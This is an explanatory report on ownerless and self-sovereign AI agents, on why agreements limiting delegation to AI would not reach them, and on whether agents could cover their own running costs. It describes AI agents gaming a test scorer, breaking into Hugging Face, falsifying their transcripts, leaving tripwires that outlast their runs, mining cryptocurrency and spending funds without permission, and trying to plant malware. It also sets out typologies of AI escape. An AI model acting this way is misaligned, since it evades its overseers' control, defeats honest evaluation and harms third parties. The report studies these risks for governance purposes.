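# Ownerless AI Agents and Criminal Networks as Actors Beyond Any Agreement

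## What does it mean to be beyond any agreement?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Companies, governments and private users already give these agents a lot of work, and some researchers argue that there should be an agreed limit. A *delegation agreement* is any agreement between states or companies to limit how much work and decision-making people hand to AI. Like an arms treaty or a fishing quota, it would depend on parties that can make promises and that lose something if they break them.

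Ownerless agents and criminal organizations fit badly into that scheme. An *ownerless agent* is an AI agent that keeps running although no identifiable person or organization controls it or takes responsibility for it. A criminal organization that uses AI does have people in charge, but no government would invite them to sign an agreement.

No broad delegation agreement exists today. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. These steps fell short of a major breakthrough, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. This is a narrow limit on delegation, and neither side has explained how it will work, according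 to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If every state and every large AI company signed a delegation agreement and meant to keep it, who would still be outside it?

### Why some people want a limit

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for limiting delegation. It focuses more on a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state than on a sudden AI takeover. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed, since firms cannot run without workers, or governments without taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system ever rebels.

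Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business to firms that don't, and a state that holds back has to worry about rivals that press ahead. Each might prefer that everybody slow down, but slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage, which is the usual reason for seeking an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues consider limiting how independently AI systems may act and what they may own. They also recognize that such limits would give people a reason to get around them and would need international coordination.

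*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technical progress. The objection applies mainly to how far disempowerment would go, because the competitive pressure requires only that today's AI be cheaper than the person it replaces. Outsiders matter because of the same pressure. If an agreement raises costs for those who keep it, anyone who ignores it gains an advantage.

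### What an agreement needs from each party

An agreement of this kind needs someone who can consent to it, conduct that others can check, and something that others can take away after a breach. Consent requires a party to be able to bind its own future conduct as well as say yes. If it can't, its promise is worth little, and the other side has no reason to give anything up in return. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled how he came to the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

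Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, offer a finer test for rules in general. In their account, rules addressed to someone work only under four conditions:

- Identifiability: there is a person or organization to address.
- Detectability: others can observe whether that party complies.
- Jurisdictional authority: some governing body has legitimate power over it.
- Responsiveness: it can understand the demand and change its behavior, and the change actually alters what the system does.

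The last part of the responsiveness condition is easy to overlook because most organizations meet it automatically. A factory's owner who is ordered to close the factory can close it, but a person who launches software sometimes loses the ability to stop it.

A state that refuses to sign an agreement is a serious but familiar problem. It has chosen not to join and may change its mind. It has a government that others can talk to, and outsiders can observe at least some of its large data centers and its trade in chips. Other states can also threaten its exports, foreign assets and diplomatic standing.

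A firm with a hidden owner is a different problem, because someone behind it can consent and has money at stake, but the authorities don't know who. Investigators can usually start with the firm's registration, its suppliers and the way it gets paid. Courts can also "pierce the veil", which means holding the people behind the company liable.

A criminal group cannot sign a treaty because no government would accept its signature, and its leaders could not ask a court to hold their own members to a promise. Its conduct is also hard to check, although victims and informants reveal some of it. But police can arrest its members and courts can seize their savings, and the fear of both affects what members do. Governments can therefore deter a criminal group even though they cannot bind it by treaty.

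An ownerless agent may leave others only keys, code and machines to deal with. It can write a promise, but nobody is answerable for keeping it, and because software can copy, split and merge, it is unclear which copy would have made it. If the agent runs inside sealed hardware, the machine's owner cannot inspect what it is doing. It cannot be imprisoned, but losing its money or computing power could stop it, if anyone can seize them.

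The policy writer Dean Ball comes close to arguing that this stake could make an agent a party of sorts in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay that treats the arrival of such agents as inevitable. An agent with a long-term objective has reason to preserve its funds and computing access, because losing them would frustrate the objective. Ball would therefore give agents permanent identifiers, let law-abiding ones trade in the legitimate economy, and blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets. In his view, a total ban would push all of them toward crime. The proposal resembles a licensing system more than an agreement, because the agent does not have to bind itself. It also works only if an agent cannot discard a blacklisted identity and start again. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) raises the same problem with legal personality for AI, because an agent with legal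 duties could evade them by working through untraceable agents it creates.

### The self-sovereign agent

The most precise description of an agent that needs nobody comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a long-running AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to keep itself going, and that makes its own plans and carries them out online, with no person having to take part along the way. It has four properties:

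- Operational independence: it performs tasks, including running programs and using online services, without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money and computing power to keep operating without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down.
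- Adaptive capability: it can modify its behavior, strategies or tools to keep performing as its environment changes.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, and Qu and colleagues describe four levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can shut the agent down by revoking a password. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that account disables it however much money it holds. A Level 3 agent starts new copies faster than others can take them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own methods when platforms change their rules or a source of income dries up. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet and that the nearest experiments mostly depend on a single source of income, typically launching novelty cryptocurrencies, but they regard the full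 version as a near-term possibility.

The levels help separate self-sovereignty from misbehavior. Ball's essay discusses an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. Those agents had gone rogue, but their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so someone could have shut them down. An agent might also be self-sovereign without misbehaving, for example if it did only lawful translation work.

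### Keys, code and machines

Most of the technology for all this is in ordinary commercial use. A *wallet* is software that holds the secret keys controlling cryptocurrency. A bank wants to know which person is behind an account, but a wallet lets any person or program with the keys spend the money, and nobody can disable it at the level of the underlying protocol. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but an administrator can still switch off the server on which the agent runs.

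A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency that keeps the value of an ordinary currency, usually because a company backs it, and that company can freeze it. Agents already make many payments in stablecoins. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a marketplace that reports 69,000 bots making 165 million transactions worth $50 million in the dollar stablecoin USDC, an average of about 30 cents per transaction. The figures suggest that small payments between machines have become routine, but they do not include how many of the bots lack an owner, and most may well have one.

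*Rented compute* is processing power that a customer buys by the hour, either from a cloud company or from a decentralized network of machine owners. A government can find and regulate a large cloud company. Networks such as Akash and io.net instead use software to match buyers with machines. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design that also describes existing services, calls this permissionless compute, meaning that anyone, including a program, can buy it without an account or the agreement of any company or jurisdiction.

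A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. An agent running inside one can create its wallet keys there, so the person who launched it never sees them. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, identify this combination of private keys and sealed hardware as a basis for an agent's control over its own assets. The protection depends on the chip's design, and the agent still needs a machine with electricity to run on.

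An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Its developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer. An agent does not have to run the model itself, because services such as Venice.ai sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without accounts.

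Hu and Rong argue that these pieces compound. An agent can escape rules addressed to its owner without being fully decentralized, because partial decentralization at several points can leave no single place from which to govern it. This is plausible, but it also means that most real agents will still depend on somebody regulators can locate, such as a stablecoin company or a hosting service.

### No owner, or an owner nobody can find

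An agent can be self-sovereign without being ownerless. Qu and colleagues' definition covers who takes part in running the agent but leaves open who profits from it. In one arrangement they describe, each copy keeps a wallet for its own expenses and passes part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Such an agent could have all four properties and still have a beneficiary for the police to look for. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent ones, because developers have more reason to build them. If they are right, many of the first agents that seem ownerless will be making money for someone.

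When an owner exists but is hidden, investigators can try to identify them by following payments, demanding records from hosting companies and offering rewards to informants. The prospect of being found may also deter some owners.

None of this helps if there is nobody to find. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls agents "feral" when their owner has died, lost the keys or, in the case of a collective, drifted away. Nothing on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions, marks the change, and the agent's wallet keeps paying the bills. The paper is also speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035, but the deaths and lost keys it starts from are ordinary. At the extreme, the paper says, the law faces "a defendant-shaped hole". The authorities then have to act directly on the keys, code and machines, or give the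 agent a new owner.

Fagan considers giving an ownerless agent a new owner. An agent may become untraceable because its owner loses it, because another AI creates it without identifying information, or because its creator wants it to be untraceable. If the agent can still be linked to a creator, Fagan would assign it to that creator, much as the law gives a calf to the cow's owner. If not, it would generally go to whoever first gains control of it, with a bounty if capturing it would not otherwise be worthwhile.

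A system can also have a known owner who cannot stop it. Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's funds. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the software kept running. Hu and Rong correctly conclude that punishment had no effect on the code, but they also cite evidence that sanctions sharply reduced the service's use because intermediary businesses complied.

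An investigator who starts with a wallet address often cannot tell whether an owner is behind it, and people have reasons to mislead. Fagan discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that someone could program an AI to do their bidding, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. Hu and Fangting imagine the opposite, an agent that satisfies a rule requiring a human owner by assembling a fake one from purchased credentials. It would therefore be unwise to accept that an agent has no owner before looking for one. Treating ownerless agents more leniently would also give owners a reason to hide or renounce their ownership.

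## How could an AI agent come to have no owner, and has it happened?

An AI agent could end up without an owner in four ways. Someone could release it on purpose and give up control, its owner could die or walk away, another agent could create it, or it could escape from the company that developed it. Deliberate release, creation by another agent and escape have each happened at least partially, while the death of an owner has so far been explored only in thought experiments. None of these cases is a confirmed ownerless agent. The closest is Spore.fun, a group of agents that issue cryptocurrencies to pay for their own computing. In most of the others, an identifiable person or company could still have switched the agent off.

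### Deliberate release

A developer can try to make an agent independent by giving it money and a public presence. Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posts on social media, has both. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that part of its money came from GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on jokes and attention), and part from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At the end of November 2025, the agent managed about $17,500.

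Truth Terminal had money, but it was not ownerless. Yu and colleagues closely examined ten agents, including Truth Terminal, and an identifiable team or a DAO operates each one. A DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) is a collective whose members usually govern it by voting with tokens. Yu and colleagues found no public wallet address for checking Truth Terminal's posts about its trades, although they later include it among the treasuries whose holdings they tracked. Even a public address would not have shown who was in charge, because the record of a payment does not show whether a person or a program approved it.

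Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, goes much further. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run on a blockchain secured by sealed hardware, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to cover their running costs, and breed successors. Some agents have survived in the market while others have died out, and some have exploited quirks of the platform. Descendants have come to behave differently from one another, and exposure to social media alone was enough to make their stated ideologies diverge.

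The important difference between the two projects is who holds the keys. Whoever runs Truth Terminal could presumably move its money at any time. Once an agent's keys are sealed in hardware, a decision to give up control of it is hard to reverse.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* makes the boldest claim about Spore.fun, that no human can reach in and stop its agents. This claim calls for caution, partly because the paper shares its first author, Botao Amber Hu, with Hu and Fangting's paper, so the two are not independent sources. Hu has also written speculative work on blockchains as a natural habitat for artificial life. In addition, people may be able to stop an agent without reaching into its sealed processor. The machine's operator can cut the power, a social media company can close the accounts, and buyers can stop buying the tokens. The agent survives all this only if it can start again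 somewhere else with money in its wallet. The extinctions show that at least some Spore.fun agents do stop, apparently because they failed in the market rather than because anyone shut them down.

### When the owner dies or loses interest

An owner can also disappear without deciding to release the agent. Hu and Fangting base their argument about such "feral" agents on the premise that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die. It freezes when its wallet runs out of money, and anyone who tops up the wallet can revive it, even decades later.

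While an agent's owner is alive, someone notices when its behavior drifts and corrects it. After the owner dies, the agent may switch to a newer model when the old one is retired, accumulate memories or modify itself, and nobody checks the result. Its environment still rewards whatever brings in money. Hu and Fangting expect that the owner's original objective will eventually no longer describe what the agent does, and that the agent will keep the habits that help it cover its costs.

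The mechanism is plausible for an agent that can change its own methods. But neglect could just as easily break an agent that can't adapt when websites change or services close. Hu and Fangting have no feral agent to observe. They developed their scenario as a game in which one side designs rules and the other attacks them, with language models helping to play both sides.

A blockchain does not register an owner's death, so a rule about dead owners needs outside witnesses. In the game, attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living person dead and take over that person's agents, or they hide a real death and keep collecting the agents' income. After a hidden death, an agent would still look owned in every record, but nobody entitled to control it would be doing so.

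*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* proposes creating ownerless agents deliberately rather than by accident. A living person signs a will, and after witnesses confirm the death, an agent starts up with money and memories that the person set aside for it. The agent would spend no more than the yield on its endowment, though gifts could also fund it. One participant from a Chinese ancestor-veneration background imagined grandchildren sending cryptocurrency to an ancestor's agent as an offering, which the agent could spend on its own computing. An agent with loyal donors would not have to compete for work, which would matter for a delegation agreement. So far, participants have only drafted such wills and tried them out in simulation, and the researchers have activated none of them.

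The crash in the market for AI-agent tokens is the nearest thing to real evidence that agents have lost their owners. Yu and colleagues found that tokens tied to 11 agent projects had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. A fall like that gives a founder a reason to leave and makes it harder for the abandoned agent to raise money by selling tokens. Many agents therefore probably lose their owner and their income at about the same time.

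A registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain suggests something similar. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) compares agents' registrations with signs of actual use, such as declared services, customer feedback and transfers, and finds early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". Because an unmaintained entry is not a working agent, if many owners abandoned agents like these, they would probably leave many dormant accounts and few, if any, feral agents.

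Like Tornado Cash, The DAO, an early investment collective that ran on Ethereum, was software without any AI that outlasted its makers' control. Hu and Fangting write that halting its code in 2016 took a contested split of the entire network. They use the case to show how permanent such code is, but it also shows that the people who run a blockchain can override the code if enough of them agree and accept the consequences.

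### When one agent sets up another

An agent with a wallet could rent a server, pay for access to a model and install a second agent on the server. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a software framework for AI agents, reportedly did most of this, buying a server and AI credits with bitcoin. If the reports are accurate, an agent can now pay for hosting and a model without a person making either purchase.

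They do not establish that either agent lacked an owner. Somebody installed the first one, and its bitcoin presumably came from somebody too. How much of the purchase a person prompted also matters. In the same month, agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, seemed to found religions and declare hostility toward humanity. Li found in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that those stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. Li used timing to tell prompted posts from unprompted ones. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular "heartbeat" cycle, so an agent left alone posts at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it disturbs that pattern. This does not make the bitcoin purchase a hoax, but it is a reason to want timing records, or equally good evidence, before treating the purchase as the agent's own initiative.

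Even if a person started the process, ownership could become harder to trace with each generation. An investigator could probably connect a second agent to the first through the payment for its server. If the second agent created new keys in sealed hardware and launched a third, the investigator might find little more than transfers between wallets. Spore.fun's agents are a better example of this than the OpenClaw purchase because they already breed.

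### Escape from a developer

People use the word "escape" for several different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four:

- Breaking in: gaining unauthorized access to somebody else's system.
- Breaking out: leaving the environment in which a developer has tried to confine the agent.
- Full escape: getting beyond the developer's control altogether.
- Insider infiltration: working against an organization from a position inside it.

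On October 9, 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened and that full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. Of the four, full escape would most directly leave an agent without an owner.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved both an escape and a break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

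On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of target software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. Some agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Many searched Artifactory, the shared store from which they installed software, and found traces of other agents in its cache. One agent set up a message board in Artifactory, where agents posted by creating folders. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

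Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. Drawing on a published paper about ExploitGym, they reasoned that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they put most of their effort into ways of fooling that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the fake flags would have passed.

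This effort led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues give the sequence:

- On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.
- Early on July 11, the same agent found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data.
- That afternoon, another agent managed to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and agents began to move through the company's systems.

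About 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had already concluded that their tasks had no answer.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data omits some of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. The exact counts are therefore uncertain. The attack itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected one, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

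How the attack ended matters more for ownership than how it began, because it shows how much the attack depended on runs that OpenAI was hosting and paying for. By the morning of July 12, many of the runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents had found little that helped with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended then, so this was not a test of whether OpenAI could stop the agents if they resisted.

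The agents also did little to prolong their own existence. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, to gain information for the rest. Others left "tripwires", small programs that sent information back to the board after the agent had stopped running. A group that keeps working as its members come and go could outlast any of them, but this one still needed OpenAI to keep launching agents.

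An agent might be able to escape fully without stealing its own model. After breaking out, it could rent a server, start an open-weight model there, and pass its instructions and some money to that model. The new agent might be less capable, but the developer would have no power over it. Separate experiments test whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other people's computers.

Some smaller incidents involved money more directly. An agent from an Alibaba-affiliated group mined cryptocurrency during training, and an OpenAI agent spent test tokens from another wallet. Mining turns computing power into money without a customer, so it is an obvious source of income for an agent with no owner, but in this case the developers were presumably supplying the computing power. Test tokens normally have no market value, so the OpenAI agent used funds without permission but did not support itself.

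Other agents have acted against outsiders during tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how, during evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. A known organization was running these agents too.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that incidents like these are mainly a security problem. They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that rogue agents drew public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The second point is only partly right, because agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About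 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such a substitution. The substitutions were small, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned the scorer, not human investigators. But an agent that wanted to hide from its owner could use the same technique.

### How the cases measure up

The table compares each case with Qu and colleagues' four properties of a self-sovereign agent. Feral agents have no row because nobody has documented one.

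| Case | Operational independence | Resource autonomy | Persistence | Adaptive capability | Who could still switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Unclear: a person may approve its actions | Partial: it has funds, but its operators may control them | Not shown | Not shown | Its operators |
| Spore.fun | Yes, as reported | Yes, while its tokens sell | Partial: it breeds successors, but some agents die out | Partial: descendants change their behavior | Reportedly nobody directly; hosts could cut the power |
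| OpenClaw purchase | Unclear: a person may have prompted it | Partial: it could spend, but its bitcoin probably came from a person | Partial: it obtained a second server | Not shown | Whoever ran the first agent; the server company |
| Hugging Face incident | Yes, for the length of a run | No: OpenAI supplied the computing | No: activity fell once the runs ended | Yes: agents built tools and changed methods | OpenAI |
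| Mining during training | Partial: it acted without instructions, inside a training run | Partial: it mined, but on its developers' computing | Not shown | Not shown | Its developers |
| Spending of test tokens | Partial: it acted without permission, inside a test | No | Not shown | Not shown | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face agents were the most capable in the table, but they had no money of their own. The agents with money were mostly simple programs for selling or promoting tokens. No case combines that level of capability with money, although there is no technical barrier to doing so. Criminals have an obvious reason to combine them, but an agent that works for criminals has an owner.

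### What a wallet does not do

Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities, first published the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* on June 8, 2026. The survey argues that crypto projects often overstate how independent an agent becomes when it is given a wallet, Coin Insider reported. People can still switch off the agent's server, change its rules or block its access to the systems it relies on, according to a summary carried by MEXC.

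Commercial products fit this view. The same summary mentions MetaMask's wallet for agents, which works within rules the user sets, and Robinhood's separate accounts for agents, which keep the agents away from a customer's main assets. A company that sells agents to owners has no commercial reason to remove the owner.

Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 after examining 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects. They classed 1,035 as trading or investment agents and selected ten projects for close study. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two put money into passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but even for these, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the software traded on its own or a person signed each transaction.

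The people who build the tools said much the same. A team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for trading agents, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Trading on a blockchain is an optional add-on in ElizaOS, so some of the agents built with it cannot trade at all. The team at Virtuals Protocol, on which more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, said that most of them were basic connections to other services and that few were advanced. Most of these agents do not seem independent enough to raise the question of whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs.

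This evidence is stronger against the projects' marketing than against the existence of ownerless agents. Yu and colleagues chose projects with many users or valuable tokens and left out bots that people host themselves, so their sample would have missed an ownerless agent that avoided attention. Their account of how the ten projects work dates from November 2025, months before the Hugging Face incident. On the other hand, two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, an investment firm that would have little to gain from playing down a market for crypto agents.

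The IC3 survey, edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, also warns that combining AI agents with decentralization and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". It adds that researchers still need to find out which such threats are realistic and what would work against them. This warning is compatible with the survey's scepticism because somebody usually runs the server today and can turn the agent off, but a market in rented computing could let the agent move when one operator refuses to host it. How much protection this gives the agent depends on whether the market is as decentralized as it looks, and the survey notes that many crypto projects are decentralized in name only.

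To confirm that an agent has no owner, an investigator would need to show that nobody has its keys, directs it or collects its money. Sourbut judges that full escape remains hypothetical, but that judgment concerns agents that get away from their developers, and the strongest candidate so far for an ownerless agent is one that its developers let go. The most useful evidence about Spore.fun would be a public attempt by the people who launched it to stop one of its agents.

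## Can an AI agent earn more than it costs to run?

An AI agent can probably earn more than it costs to run in a few narrow kinds of work, but there is little evidence that it can keep this up for months without human help. The best models now complete about a fifth of a sample of freelance projects to a professional standard, and an agent that ran a small shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks. The cost of running an agent is also falling very fast, but an ownerless agent benefits less from this because its competitors' costs are falling too.

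### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue, the average over good and bad outcomes. The costs are:

- C_inf: inference, which means running the language model itself.
- C_tool: outside software and data services that the agent uses.
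- C_cloud: renting a server and storage.
- C_tx: fees on cryptocurrency transactions.
- C_retry: model calls and tool use wasted on failed attempts.

Two figures that Qu and colleagues report for different systems illustrate the condition. The AI company MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. A developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If one agent had both that cost and that income, running it nonstop would cost $168 a week and leave a surplus of $32. The agent would need just over five weeks to save enough to pay for a copy's first week. A 20% rise in costs would bring the weekly bill to $201.60 and eliminate the surplus.

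The example is only illustrative, because one figure comes from a vendor and the other from a social media post. The $1 an hour may not cover all five costs, but the blogging agent may not have needed to run all week.

### Freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark from Scale Labs and the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the most direct test of whether agents could make a living as freelancers. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as 3D modeling, video, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project cost $200 and took the professional 11.5 hours, but some large projects raise the average price to $632.60. Three experts compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would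 accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched in 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October 2026 Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%.

If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its 15.8% success rate would bring in about $100 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project, a limit chosen so that most projects would finish below it, so Fable 5 might have made a small profit or a small loss. The assumption of equal success has some support, because the Center found that success did not fall on projects that took people longer. But most of the income would come from a few large projects,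 and the expected revenue on a typical $200 job is only $32.

The calculation also assumes that clients would keep hiring a contractor that fails most of the time. An agent could do better by sticking to work it is good at, and Qu and colleagues point out that it only needs to be profitable in a narrow field or part of the time. Even then, it has to recognize when its work is good enough to deliver, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output. The center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human experts accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on a check like this could send clients about two bad pieces of work for every good one.

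The RLI also leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such benchmarks would not mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An ownerless agent would have to find its own clients, agree on what they want and deal with their complaints.

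### Running a shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, using equipment and software from Andon Labs. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

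Much of the improvement came from making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue.

People still stocked the shelves, checked purchases and helped resolve the agents' problems with customers. It is unclear whether the reported profits account for the cost of running the models, and they probably don't account for the value of this human help. Anthropic concluded that agents were close to running a business by themselves but could not do it yet.

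Andon Labs has since opened a store in San Francisco where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026). A company running an experiment can absorb these mistakes, but for an agent with a surplus of $32 a week, one bad order could use up a month's savings.

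### Trading and theft

Trading might suit an agent better because it needs no customers, but the evidence that agents profit from it is weak. Qu and colleagues cite several studies of trading agents but give no returns after fees and model costs. People may have approved the trades that Yu and colleagues examined. There is no good reason yet to assume that an ownerless agent could beat the many firms that already trade with software.

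An agent that holds money can also lose it quickly. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent that tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Victims usually cannot reverse such payments. An agent with a surplus of $32 a week would need 60 years to replace $100,000. An agent can therefore meet the break-even condition on average and still go bankrupt if its reserve is too small.

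An agent could earn money by theft without customers or trading skill. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project under Anthropic's fellowship program, tested in simulation how much agents could take from *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Three models together took up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. This total is a poor guide to profit, because the researchers already knew the contracts were vulnerable and two cases made up 92% of the money.

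A second test, in October 2025, was closer to the situation of an agent that has to find its own targets. Xiao and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known weaknesses. The agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, which left a surplus of $218. The test would have lost money if the agents had found only one of the flaws.

Newer models would probably find more flaws at a lower cost, as Xiao and colleagues expected. But only the first thief to exploit a flaw gets the money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. Developers can also use the same kind of agent to fix their contracts before anyone steals from them.

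### Why lower costs may not mean higher profits

AI's running costs are falling faster than those of any other major technology the research group Epoch AI has compared. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in math, science and games, and consider the figure reasonably representative but not exact.

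If all the costs in the blogging example fell this fast, the agent's weekly costs would drop from $168 to about $13 after a year. With income still at $200 a week, it could save for a copy's first week in about half a day. In practice, server rental and transaction fees will probably fall more slowly than the price of running a model. The cost of finishing a job that a customer accepts may also fall more slowly, because it takes more than answering benchmark questions.

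Income would not stay at $200 either, because everyone else can use the same cheap models. As long as a kind of work leaves a surplus, people and companies have a reason to launch more agents to do it. Each agent can undercut the others and still cover its costs, so prices fall until little surplus is left. Blogs funded by advertising would face a similar problem, because more posts would compete for the same readers.

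An agent could have a very large number of competitors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. Most would presumably have owners. An agent with a new skill might still earn well for a while. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, possibly because the first sellers can charge extra until competitors catch up.

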